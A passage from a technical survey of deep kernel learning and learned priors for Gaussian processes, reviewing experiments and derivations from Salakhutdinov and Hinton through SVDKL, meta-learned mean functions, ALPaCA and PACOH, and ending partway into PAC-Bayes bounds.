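*Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007) fitted a feature map with 2.8 million weights using at most 1,000 labelled examples, with most of the information for the weights coming from unlabelled images. Salakhutdinov and Hinton first trained a deep belief network, a stack of layers that learn one at a time to model the activity of the layer below. The learning rule strengthens the connection between an input and a hidden unit if the two are active together more often in the data than in the layer's reconstruction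 of the data, and weakens it if they are active together less often. Once a layer is trained, its activity becomes the data for the next. They then replaced each unit's random on-off state with its probability of being on, applied a squared-exponential kernel to the 1,000 top-level features, and fine-tuned all the weights to maximize the marginal likelihood.

In their main test, the model had to read the orientation of a face from a small grey-level image. They rotated, cropped and shrank photographs of 40 people to make 13,000 patches, with angles from −90° to +90°. The 12,000 training patches came from 30 people and the 1,000 test patches from the other ten. A constant guess would have a root-mean-square error of about 52 degrees. Their errors in degrees, with one shared length scale, were:

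| Labelled patches | GP on pixels | GP on principal components | GP on pretrained features | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.24 | 18.13 | 17.94 | 15.28 |
| 500 | 17.25 | 14.75 | 12.71 | 7.25 |
| 1,000 | 16.33 | 14.86 | 11.22 | 6.42 |

With 100 labels, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than a GP trained on raw pixels with 1,000 labels. The gain from fine-tuning looks smaller against a stronger baseline, a GP on the pretrained features with a separate length scale for each feature. With 1,000 labels, this baseline had an error of 8.77 degrees, and fine-tuning lowered it to 6.31. On a second task, estimating the value of a handwritten digit, fine-tuning reduced the error only from 1.07 to 1.03.

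These results provide little evidence on whether the marginal likelihood alone can control millions of weights, because Salakhutdinov and Hinton penalised large weights during pretraining, made only a few passes through the data, and expected the labels to adjust the features slightly. They also reported no measure of the error bars in regression.

### Small networks trained on labels alone

Calandra and colleagues dropped the unsupervised stage and trained the feature map entirely on the marginal likelihood. They used small networks and focused on functions with abrupt changes, which smooth kernels fit badly.

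In the first experiment, the function was a step from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The 100 training inputs came from a standard normal distribution, and the 500 test inputs were evenly spaced between −5 and 5. The network had six hidden units and two outputs, for a total of 26 weights and biases. The test error was 0.58 with a squared-exponential kernel on the raw input, 0.14 with the arcsine kernel from Williams's infinitely wide network, and 0.02 with the learned feature map.

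Calandra and colleagues noted that the learned model's error bars stayed small over the whole range. The 100 training inputs were drawn from a standard normal, so on average only 0.3 of them would lie beyond ±3, where 40% of the test inputs were. The narrow bars there were right because the true function is flat in that region. If the function had started to rise or fall at $x=3$, the training data and the error bars would have been much the same.

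They did find one error of this kind, in which the model sometimes put the jump in slightly the wrong place when few training inputs lay near it. They attributed this to overfitting of the feature map, which is a single fitted function with no uncertainty of its own. A distribution over feature maps would represent uncertainty about where the jump is, but it has no closed form. They also warned that the model tends to overfit when the network has more parameters than data points.

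Their real-world data came from a two-legged walking robot. The model predicted the left knee angle from the other joint angles and the foot-contact sensors, training on 400 consecutive measurements and testing on the next 500. The learned feature map improved the test error only from 0.20 to 0.19, and the average negative log predictive density from −0.13 to −0.18. A variant with a purely linear feature map failed, with an error of 0.03 on the training data and 0.66 on the test data. It also had the worst marginal likelihood of the six models, so selecting by marginal likelihood would have ruled it out. The optimiser had probably stopped at a poor local maximum, a problem that Calandra and colleagues say can be severe when the network is large.

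### A linear base kernel

The simplest base kernel is the dot product, $k_0(z,z') = \sigma_w^2\, z^\top z'$. Consider a network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, $f(x) = \boldsymbol\beta^\top g(x)$, and give the $Q$ output weights independent Gaussian priors with variance $\sigma_w^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = g(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol\beta\boldsymbol\beta^\top]\, g(x') = \sigma_w^2\, g(x)^\top g(x'),$$

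which is the same kernel. So DKL with a linear base kernel is Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer, often called the neural linear model. It averages over the output weights and fits all the others by maximisation. With $Z$ for the $n \times Q$ matrix of training features and a mean function of zero,

$$A = \frac{Z^\top Z}{\sigma_n^2} + \frac{I}{\sigma_w^2}, \qquad \mu(x_*) = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\, g(x_*)^\top A^{-1} Z^\top \mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x_*) = g(x_*)^\top A^{-1} g(x_*).$$

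The matrix to invert is now $Q \times Q$, so computation grows as $nQ^2 + Q^3$ instead of $n^3$. In 2015, Snoek and colleagues put a parametric Bayesian model of this kind on top of a deep network for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to choose each costly experiment.

A model that is linear in the network's features takes little computation, but its error bars differ from those of a squared-exponential base kernel on the same features. With one feature, $\sigma_w = 1$, $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and a single observation at $z=1$, the linear model's standard deviation of $f$ is 0.10 at $z=1$ and 0.30 at $z=3$, because the model is a line through the origin and one measurement nearly determines its slope. With a squared-exponential base kernel of length scale 1, the standard deviation is 0.10 at $z=1$ but 0.99 at $z=3$. Wilson and colleagues describe such a kernel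 as an extra hidden layer with infinitely many units. No finite data set can determine all of their weights, so uncertainty remains between and beyond the observed features.

### Inducing points and grids

Keeping such a base kernel on large data sets requires approximation. Inducing-point methods pick $m$ locations $U$ and treat the function everywhere else as if its values at $U$ determined it:

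$$K \approx K_{XU}\, K_{UU}^{-1}\, K_{UX},$$

where $K_{XU}$ holds the kernel values between training inputs and inducing points. The cost falls from order $n^3$ to order $m^2n + m^3$. With 100,000 examples and 500 inducing points, this is about 25 billion operations instead of 170 trillion.

The inducing-point approximation can make the error bars too small. Under a squared-exponential kernel, an input far from every inducing point has almost no covariance with them, so the approximate prior variance there falls to zero and the model becomes certain where it has the least information. A variant called FITC restores the correct prior variance of each individual output. Wilson and Nickisch (2015) also report in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)* that using few inducing points often severely harms predictions and prevents the model from learning a detailed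 kernel.

They made many inducing points affordable by placing them on a regular grid and interpolating. If an input lies 30% of the way from grid point $a$ to grid point $b$, its covariance with any other grid point $u$ is roughly $0.7\,k(a,u) + 0.3\,k(b,u)$. Collecting these coefficients in a matrix $W$ gives

$$K \approx W K_{UU} W^\top.$$

In one dimension each row of $W$ has two nonzero entries for linear interpolation and four for the more accurate cubic version. The grid also makes $K_{UU}$ very regular. On a grid of 100 by 100 points it has 100 million entries, but if the kernel is a product over the two dimensions, it can be built from two matrices of 10,000 entries each. An iterative solver then needs only fast matrix–vector products, and a further approximation gives the determinant. *Thoughts on Massively Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2015) puts the computation at order $n$, compared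 with order $m^2n$ for the usual fast methods.

However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with one hundred points per axis has ten billion points in five dimensions, and about five dimensions is the practical limit. Deep kernels avoid this problem because the grid lies in feature space, and the network can have as few outputs as needed. The regression networks in *Deep Kernel Learning* had two output units for this reason, so the kernel compared examples only by their positions on a learned plane. One of the data sets has 385 inputs per example, and any continuous map from 385 dimensions to two must send many different inputs to the same point.

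### Small batches and the variational bound

The grid did not solve the problem of small batches, and it did not handle classification. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, a method abbreviated to SVDKL, replaced the marginal likelihood with a lower bound that handles both. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the function values at the inducing points, and let $q(\mathbf{u})$ be a Gaussian with adjustable mean and covariance. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm,

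$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid f_i)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{u})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{u})\big].$$

The first part is a sum over examples, so the sum over a random batch of $B$ examples, multiplied by $n/B$, is an unbiased estimate of it. Random samples from $q$ approximate the expectations when the outputs are class labels. The last part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior.

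The bound equals the log marginal likelihood minus the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. Training can therefore raise the bound by finding a kernel that gives the data a higher marginal likelihood, or one with a posterior that $q$ can approximate more closely.

SVDKL also applies a separate GP to each feature, or to small groups of features, and mixes the GPs' outputs linearly. This keeps the grids low-dimensional even when the network produces many features.

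Ten years later, *SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) further reduced the computation that inducing points require. It uses the Laplace kernel $e^{-\theta|x-x'|}$ and a fixed grid that halves its spacing at each level. The approximate GP is then a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions with Gaussian weights, so it is again Bayesian linear regression on features. At any input, only one bump per level is nonzero, plus two functions that cover the whole interval. A prediction therefore needs nine functions on a grid of 129 points and 12 on a grid of 1,025. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SIKA-GP took 17 seconds per pass through the training data, against 47 for SVDKL. It was not measurably better calibrated, because the calibration errors for the predicted classes, 4.06% and 4.10%, differed by less than the variation between runs. The paper's regression tests used several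 GPs stacked in layers and included no deep kernels.

### The 2016 experiments

Wilson and colleagues tested DKL on 16 regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with between 2,565 and 2,049,280 examples. They first trained an ordinary network on squared error, then fitted a GP to its top-level features, and finally trained everything together on the marginal likelihood. One baseline was the ordinary network with the same architecture. The others were GPs on the raw inputs, which used a fast approximation to the kernel. For DKL they tried both a squared-exponential base kernel and a spectral mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves multiplied by cosines that can represent repeating patterns. These are the test errors on seven of the sets:

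| Data set | Examples | Inputs | Squared-exponential GP | Best GP | Network | DKL, squared-exponential | DKL, spectral mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 2,565 | 128 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Skillcraft | 3,338 | 19 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 20 | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pumadyn | 8,192 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
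| Kin40k | 40,000 | 8 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CTslice | 53,500 | 385 | 7.13 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Electric | 2,049,280 | 11 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

DKL with the spectral mixture did at least as well as the plain network on all 16 datasets. The gains were mostly modest, with a median reduction in error of about 9%. On Gas, the difference of 0.02 was well within the standard deviation of 0.06. On Parkinsons and Pumadyn, a GP with a well-chosen kernel and no network was more accurate than DKL. The extra computing time was usually small. On Electric, the GP layer added 2% to the network's running time with the squared-exponential kernel and 41% with the spectral mixture.

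Wilson and colleagues also returned to the face patches, with a convolutional network and all 12,000 training labels. The error was 6.07 degrees, against 6.42 for Salakhutdinov and Hinton's model with 1,000 labels, a reduction of only a third of a degree with twelve times as many labels. The learned kernel was still a clear improvement on a kernel on raw pixels. When test faces were sorted by angle, DKL gave high covariance to faces at similar angles, while the pixel kernel's covariances were diffuse.

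Wilson and colleagues tested SVDKL only on classification, but they compared training the network and GP jointly with fitting a GP to the trained network's frozen features. The largest task was to predict delays for 5.9 million US flights from eight variables. They reported accuracies of 77.3% for the network alone, 77.5% for a GP on its frozen features and 78.1% for SVDKL. An earlier variational GP without a network reached about 67.5%. On this and four other tabular data sets, fitting a GP to the frozen features raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and joint training added another 0.4 to 3.3.

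### Automatic calibration of complexity

In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson and colleagues claimed that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". "Calibration" here means balancing fit against complexity, not getting the error bars right. They supported the claim by citing the Occam's razor argument and the textbook by Rasmussen and Williams.

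That argument does not cover fitted hyperparameters, which here included the network's weights. The network for Gas had about 655,000 weights and biases, or 255 per example, and on 15 of the 16 data sets the network had more parameters than there were examples. Calandra and colleagues had warned about this case two years earlier. The SVDKL paper also credits variational inference with "automatic regularization to avoid overfitting", but the divergence term in the variational objective applies only to the function values at the inducing points, and the weights have no prior there either.

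The test errors are some evidence for the claim, since joint training never made the predictions worse than the plain network's. But the smallest of the 16 data sets had more than 2,500 examples, so none tested learning from a few dozen. Every run also began from weights already trained on squared error, so the experiments cannot show what training on the marginal likelihood does from a random start. Zhao, Tuo and Tian later found that SVDKL converged poorly on a harder image data set unless they started from a pretrained network. Ober and colleagues challenged the claim directly in 2021.

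Wilson and colleagues did not measure the calibration of the error bars or report how many test outcomes fell inside the model's 95% intervals for any of the 16 regression data sets. They compared methods by root-mean-square error, explaining that some of the alternatives had no readily available predictive distribution and that earlier work had used this score. Their only check of uncertainty in regression was a plot of a step function with its 95% band, which they judged reasonable over the whole domain. The SVDKL paper reports log scores for classification. On the flight data, the score improved from 0.474 for the network to 0.461 for SVDKL, though higher accuracy could explain this.

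## Neural-network mean functions and priors learned from many tasks, 2018 to 2020

A neural network can also serve as the mean function of a GP. The network makes the main prediction, and the GP models its residuals. Suppose a network predicts 5 at one input and 8 at another three length scales away, and a measurement at the first input gives 6. With the kernel and noise of the earlier one-observation example, the GP moves the first prediction to 5.99 and the second to 8.01. A zero-mean GP would predict 5.94 and 0.07. The standard deviation of $f$ at the second input is 1.00 in both cases, because the variance formula does not include the mean function.

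Iwata and Ghahramani (2017), in *Improving Output Uncertainty Estimation and Generalization in Deep Learning*, proposed combining a GP with a neural network because a GP generalises by interpolating between nearby measurements, while a network can learn patterns that hold where there are no measurements nearby. They trained the network and the kernel together on the target data, using the variational bound on the marginal likelihood. On North American climate records with 1,081 training points, the combined model's average test log-likelihood over 19 variables was 1.52, against 0.96 for a zero-mean GP and 1.19 for the network alone. With 271 points, the averages were 0.82 for the combined model, 0.75 for the zero-mean GP and 0.47 for the network. The combined model beat the zero-mean GP on all 19 variables with 1,081 points, but lost to it on nine of them with 271.

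Iwata and Ghahramani argued that integrating over functions helps limit overfitting. But, as in deep kernel learning, the integral does not cover the network's weights. They also used a network with five hidden units and stopped training early based on the score on held-out data. These two precautions may have limited overfitting more than the integral did.

### The missing penalty

As noted earlier, the complexity penalty does not contain the mean function. To see what this does to the error bars, write $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{y} - m(X)$ for the residuals and $C = sR$, where $s$ sets the overall scale of the variance and $R$ its pattern. For a given mean, the scale that maximises the marginal likelihood is

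$$\hat s = \frac{\mathbf{r}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{r}}{n},$$

and substituting it back gives

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X) = -\tfrac{n}{2}\log \hat s - \tfrac12 \log|R| - \tfrac{n}{2}(1+\log 2\pi).$$

A mean function that makes the residuals ten times smaller therefore adds $2.3n$ to the log marginal likelihood of $n$ data points, or 46 when $n = 20$. It also makes every error bar ten times narrower. A mean that passes through all the data drives the estimated variance to zero and the likelihood to infinity, as in the earlier two-point example.

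A milder version of this problem occurs in ordinary linear regression. With 20 points, independent noise and a mean function with 15 adjustable coefficients, the estimated noise variance averages $(20-15)/20$, or a quarter, of the true one. At that value, the 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and would contain only 67% of new outcomes even if the fitted mean were exactly right.

In *Meta-Learning Mean Functions for Gaussian Processes*, Fortuin, Strathmann and Rätsch (2019) used images of handwritten digits to test a mean function fitted to the target data. The model had to predict each pixel's brightness from its coordinates, given a few known pixels. With three known pixels, the mean squared error was 0.200 with the fitted mean function and 0.112 for a zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel. With 300, the errors were 0.041 and 0.022. The fitted mean function also gave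 a worse log-likelihood for every number of known pixels they tried.

The same problem appeared in later engineering work. *Operator Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates a case in which a network mean trained jointly with the kernel interpolated the data, leaving tiny residuals and a nearly singular kernel matrix. The remedy was to fix the kernel's parameters while training the network. *Efficient modeling of sub-kilometer surface wind with Gaussian processes and neural networks* (2024) reports that training the mean first generally worked better than training it jointly with the kernel. Fixing the kernel's parameters stops the variance from collapsing, but the error bars then depend on the chosen values. Pretraining the mean does not prevent the collapse if the GP later estimates its variance from the same data, because the residuals there are still too small.

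### Learning the prior from other tasks

Fortuin and colleagues solved this by keeping the target data out of the fitting. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a new patient's blood values from a few measurements, and has records of thousands of earlier patients. Each earlier patient's records form a meta-training task, a small data set with its own underlying function. If the new patient comes from the same population, these data sets show what the new patient's function is likely to look like. Learning a prior this way is a form of meta-learning, which uses many tasks to learn how to learn a new one.

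The objective is the sum of the log marginal likelihoods of the $T$ tasks:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(\mathbf{y}_i\mid X_i,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{r}_i^\top C_i^{-1}\mathbf{r}_i - \tfrac12\log|C_i| - \tfrac{n_i}{2}\log 2\pi\Big].$$

All tasks share the hyperparameters $\theta$, which include the weights of the mean and kernel networks, but each task has its own function, which the integral averages out. (Equation 7 in the paper lacks the minus sign on the data-fit term. Taken literally it would reward large residuals, but the experiments used standard GP software, so this is probably just a misprint.) The procedure is:

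1. Take one meta-training task and compute its log marginal likelihood under the current prior.
2. Move the weights a small step uphill, and go on to the next task.
3. Repeat over all the tasks until the weights settle, then freeze them.
4. Condition the frozen prior on the target data with the usual formulas for the posterior mean and variance.

The penalty on the mean is still missing, but one mean function now has to serve many different functions. A simple case has an exact solution. If every task has the same $n$ inputs, and the prior can take any mean vector and any covariance matrix there, the sum is largest at

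$$\hat{\mathbf{m}} = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T \mathbf{y}_i, \qquad \hat C = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T(\mathbf{y}_i-\hat{\mathbf{m}})(\mathbf{y}_i-\hat{\mathbf{m}})^\top.$$

The learned mean is the average over tasks, and the learned covariance describes how tasks vary around that average. With many tasks, this variation is a sound basis for the error bars on a new task. With a single task, $\hat{\mathbf{m}} = \mathbf{y}_1$ and $\hat C = 0$, which is the collapse described above.

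### Why learn the mean as well as the kernel

Most earlier work on learning GP priors from tasks had kept the mean at zero and learned only the kernel. Fortuin and colleagues give a counter-example to the assumption that a kernel can hold all useful prior knowledge. Suppose the true function is known in advance to be zero in one region and nonzero in another, and all the observations happen to fall in the first. The outputs are then all zero, so the posterior mean under a zero-mean prior is

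$$\mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{0} = 0$$

at every input, whatever the kernel. If the known function is the mean function instead, the residuals are zero and the prediction is right everywhere, again whatever the kernel.

A kernel can encode part of this knowledge. With $k(x,x') = a^2 g(x)g(x')$, every function in the prior is a random multiple of the known function $g$. One accurate observation where $g$ is nonzero determines the multiple, but observations where $g$ is zero leave its size and sign unknown. The advantage of the mean is therefore greatest when data are few. Fortuin and colleagues agree that with enough data a suitable kernel can approximate the true function to any accuracy.

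They also argue that a mean function is easier to learn because it can be any function, while a kernel must be positive semi-definite. This argument is weaker for deep kernels, which are positive semi-definite for any choice of network weights.

### Steps, sinusoids and patients

The first check used functions from a GP with a known sinusoidal mean. After training on 1,000 functions, the model with the learned mean had an average squared error of 0.80 when given one observation, compared with 0.79 for the true mean and 1.21 for a zero mean. With 20 observations, all three errors rounded to zero.

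Step functions are harder for a GP. Each function in this experiment jumped either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, at a random place between −1 and 1, and the inputs were 50 evenly spaced points from −2 to 2. Fortuin and colleagues trained the priors on 10,000 such functions and tested them on 1,000 sampled ones, with 1, 5 or 20 observations each:

| Prior | Squared error, 1 point | 5 points | 20 points | Log-likelihood, 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
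|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GP | 0.335 | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Learned kernel | 0.323 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Learned mean | 0.196 | 0.095 | 0.027 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Both learned | 0.186 | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

With one observation, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the mean and nearly all the gain in log-likelihood from the kernel, as the posterior formulas would suggest. The log-likelihoods can probably be trusted only for ranking the methods. If all test points had the same predictive variance, the average log density could be at most −0.87 with a squared error of 0.335, far below the reported 0.28.

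The step experiment is weak evidence for using a neural network as the mean function. If the two step directions were equally common, the average over tasks was 0.5 at every input, so a constant mean of 0.5 would have done as well as a network. The plain GP used a constant mean of zero, which was a poor choice.

The kernel also kept the error higher than necessary. A function that is 0 at the far left must be 1 at the far right, so the values at the two ends are negatively correlated around their mean of 0.5. With the ideal mean and covariance, and directions equally common, one noise-free observation at a random input would reduce the squared error to 0.125. If correlations cannot be negative, as with a squared-exponential base kernel, the best possible error is 0.18, close to the 0.186 in the table.

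Even the ideal mean and covariance would not give the right distribution for a step. Myers and Sardana (2020), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning Through Variational Gaussian Processes*, note that these models predict a roughly Gaussian distribution for each output, which can seriously harm predictions for discontinuous functions. If an output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation (both 0.5) has a 50% interval from 0.16 to 0.84. That interval contains neither outcome, and the 95% interval contains both. Myers and Sardana's method passes the GP's output through a further network, which allows non-Gaussian predictions but means the marginal likelihood no longer has a closed form.

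On the digit task with three known pixels, a GP with a mean function learned from other images had an error of 0.090, against 0.112 for the plain GP. Learning both the mean and kernel functions raised the error to 0.151, even though this model had the best log-likelihood. With 300 known pixels, its error was still 0.059, nearly three times the plain GP's 0.022.

The hospital example used real data from 4,000 intensive-care patients for training and 4,000 for testing. The model used a patient's first 24 hours of data to predict the next 24. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, the squared error was 82.9 with a learned kernel alone, 14.0 with a learned mean alone and 9.2 with both. For haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells, the squared error was 837 with the learned kernel alone and about 20 with either model that had a learned mean. The square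 root of 837 is about 29, and haematocrit in such patients is typically around 30, so the zero-mean model's predictions were probably returning to zero after the last measurement. Subtracting the average value first would have removed much of that difference. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was an exception: the learned kernel alone did better than the learned mean alone.

### ALPaCA and Deep Kernel Transfer

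A year earlier, Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, had learned a mean and a kernel together from one network, in a method for robotics called ALPaCA. It is a neural linear model that also learns the prior over its output weights from the tasks. For a single output, if these weights have prior mean $\bar{\boldsymbol\beta}$ and covariance $\sigma_n^2\Lambda^{-1}$, the result is a GP with

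$$m(x) = \bar{\boldsymbol\beta}^\top g(x), \qquad k(x,x') = \sigma_n^2\, g(x)^\top \Lambda^{-1} g(x').$$

To match how the model will be used, each training step picks a task, splits its data at a random point, conditions on the data before the split and scores the predictions for the data after it. By the chain rule of probability, if only the next output were scored, the average over splits would be the task's log marginal likelihood divided by the number of outputs, apart from the term for the first output. Harrison and colleagues instead scored all the remaining outputs.

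Harrison and colleagues tested ALPaCA on sine waves with random amplitude and phase. One observation gave a good estimate nearly everywhere, and after five the estimated variance was close to zero. Such a small variance is reasonable, because every sine wave of a given frequency is a weighted sum of one sine and one cosine, and two well-placed measurements determine both weights. A version whose network was trained without conditioning on data also gave small variances, but its predictions were wrong. ALPaCA would fail in the same way on a wave of another frequency, since its variance does not depend on the measured outputs. They suggest blending ALPaCA with an ordinary kernel GP where safety matters.

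*Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels* (Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Kernel Transfer, which keeps the mean at zero and learns only a deep kernel from the tasks. Each training step maximises the log marginal likelihood of one task. On a similar family of waves with five observations each, the squared error was 0.08 with a spectral-mixture base kernel and 1.38 with a squared-exponential one. A deep kernel trained on the five points alone had an error of 2.08 even with the spectral mixture. Learning from tasks and using a base kernel that could represent repetition therefore both made a large difference. On inputs beyond the range seen in training, the model with the spectral mixture had an error of 0.10, compared with 5.92 for ALPaCA, but these inputs still belonged to the same family of waves, which a periodic kernel can continue. The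 evidence for the error bars in regression was mainly visual. For example, the variance of the predicted head angle rose when most of one face image was covered.

### Too few tasks

Patacchiola and colleagues argued that the tasks together contain enough points for type-II maximum likelihood to avoid overfitting, but the number of tasks also matters. Ten tasks with 1,000 points each supply 10,000 outputs but only ten examples of a function. In the exact solution above, five tasks give a variance that is on average 20% too small at each input. If there are 50 shared inputs and no more than 50 tasks, $\hat C$ is singular and the likelihood again has no upper limit. A real network cannot produce every possible covariance matrix, so the effect should be milder in practice, by an amount that depends on the network and its training.

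Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely left this problem open. Fortuin and colleagues' prior can also overfit the meta-training tasks, although, as they said, it cannot overfit target data it never sees. When there are too few tasks, more can be generated. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes using a theoretical model of efficient coding to make synthetic training tasks for work with biological data. The prior then also inherits any errors in the theory.

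In *PACOH*, Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) measured how much a GP with a learned mean and kernel overfits its meta-training tasks, before adding a hyper-prior to regularise them. In two synthetic environments, the error was much lower on the meta-training tasks than on new ones, especially with fewer than 100 tasks, but the gap disappeared as the number of tasks grew. On calibration sessions of a Swiss X-ray laser, the learned prior had a higher prediction error than a plain GP (0.974 against 0.876). The learned prior also had a higher calibration error than the plain GP in three of five environments, though in one of these the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. On temperature sensors in a Berkeley laboratory, the learned prior reduced the prediction error from 0.276 to 0.058 but raised the calibration error from 0.119 to 0.153.

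## The partition function as a training objective, 2020 to 2023

To keep a learned GP prior from overfitting when there are few tasks, Rothfuss and colleagues put a prior on the network weights and used learning theory to decide how much that prior should count relative to the task data. The objective of their method, PACOH ("PAC-optimal hyper-posterior"), includes each task's marginal likelihood, which they call the partition function. The theory gives a new reason to train on the marginal likelihood, but only with a penalty that Fortuin and colleagues' objective lacks.

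### PAC-Bayes bounds

A model fitted to some data usually does worse on new data, and a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on how much worse. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with a chosen high probability and up to a stated margin.

Let $h$ be a candidate function, $L(h)$ its average loss on $n$ observed points, and $R(h)$ its expected loss on a new point from the same source. Before seeing the data, fix a distribution $P$ over functions and a positive number $b$. After seeing the data, pick any distribution $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data, every $Q$ satisfies

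$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R(h)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[L(h)] + \frac1b\Big(\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P] + \ln\tfrac1\delta + \Psi\Big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the bound looser the further $Q$ moves from $P$. The term $\Psi$ measures how far average losses on $n$ points can differ from expected losses. If all losses lie in a range of width $w$, $\Psi$ is at most $b^2w^2/8n$.

Two common choices are $b=\sqrt n$ and $b=n$. Suppose the loss is an error rate between 0 and 1, the divergence is 5 and $\delta = 0.05$. With 100 points, the margin above the observed loss is 0.81 for $b=\sqrt n$ and 0.20 for $b=n$. With 10,000 points, the margins are 0.08 and 0.13, respectively. In this example, $b=n$ gives the tighter bound on small data sets, but its margin stays above 0.125 however much data one collects.

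The bound only requires the prior $P$ to be independent of the data. This is a weaker requirement than in Bayesian inference, because $P$ does not have to describe how the data arose. Type-II maximum likelihood breaks this condition by fitting the prior to the same outputs that the model then learns from. The bound therefore does not cover a deep kernel or a network mean trained on the target data alone.

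### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed prior, the $Q$ with the tightest bound has a closed form, the Gibbs posterior:

$$Q^*(h) = \frac{P(h)\,e^{-bL(h)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int P(h)\,e^{-bL(h)}\,dh.$$

It gives each function its prior weight, reduced exponentially according to its loss. The partition function $Z$ makes the weights sum to one. To see why this choice is optimal, solve the first equation for $P$ and substitute it into the divergence. The result is

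$$b\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L(h)] + \mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P] = \mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,Q^*] - \ln Z.$$

On the right, only the divergence depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The loss and the divergence from the prior then sum to $-\ln Z$.

For example, take two functions with equal prior weight and average losses of 0.5 and 1.0, and let $b=10$. The Gibbs posterior gives the better function a weight of 0.993, and $-\ln Z/b$ is 0.569. The excess over 0.5 is the penalty for not knowing in advance which function is better. The penalty would be larger if only one of a hundred equally likely functions had the low loss.

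Now let the loss be the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(y_i\mid h)$, and set $b=n$. Then $bL(h)$ is the sum of the losses over all points, and

$$Z = \int P(h)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid h)\,dh.$$

The partition function here is the marginal likelihood, and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. A prior with a higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter bound on future loss, provided the prior was chosen without using these data.

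### Other values of $b$ for a Gaussian process

Rothfuss and colleagues give the GP formula only for $b=n$, but Gaussian noise gives a closed form for every $b$. Put $t=b/n$, so that $e^{-bL(h)}$ is the likelihood raised to the power $t$. A Gaussian density raised to a power is again a Gaussian, apart from a constant:

$$\mathcal{N}(y_i;\,f_i,\,\sigma_n^2)^t = (2\pi\sigma_n^2)^{(1-t)/2}\;t^{-1/2}\;\mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\,f_i,\,\sigma_n^2/t\big).$$

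Multiplying over the $n$ points and integrating out the function, as for the ordinary marginal likelihood, gives

$$\ln Z = \ln \mathcal{N}\Big(\mathbf{y};\,\mathbf{m},\,K+\tfrac{\sigma_n^2}{t}I\Big) + \frac n2\Big[(1-t)\ln(2\pi\sigma_n^2) - \ln t\Big].$$

When $t=1$, the bracket vanishes and the formula reduces to the usual one. Setting $t<1$ raises the noise variance assumed for every measurement above its real value. For 100 points and $b=\sqrt n$, the noise variance in the matrix is ten times the real one, so 100 measurements at the same place count for as much as ten. The posterior for $f$ is wider, and the computation still needs only one Cholesky factor.

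The bracket matters when training also adjusts the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. Without it, $\sigma_n^2$ would appear only as $\sigma_n^2/t$, and the optimiser could cancel the tempering by shrinking the noise. If the function is known and the residuals are pure noise, optimising the first term alone would estimate the noise variance as $t$ times the mean squared residual. Adding the bracket restores the correct estimate.

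### A bound for learning priors

Rothfuss and colleagues applied the theory to a learned prior by treating the prior $P$ as the unknown and each task as a data point. A hyper-prior $\mathcal{P}$ is a distribution over priors, fixed before anyone sees the tasks. After seeing them, the method produces another distribution over priors, the hyper-posterior $\mathcal{Q}$. The transfer error is the expected loss on a new task drawn from the same source, after one draws a prior from $\mathcal{Q}$ and updates it on that task's data.

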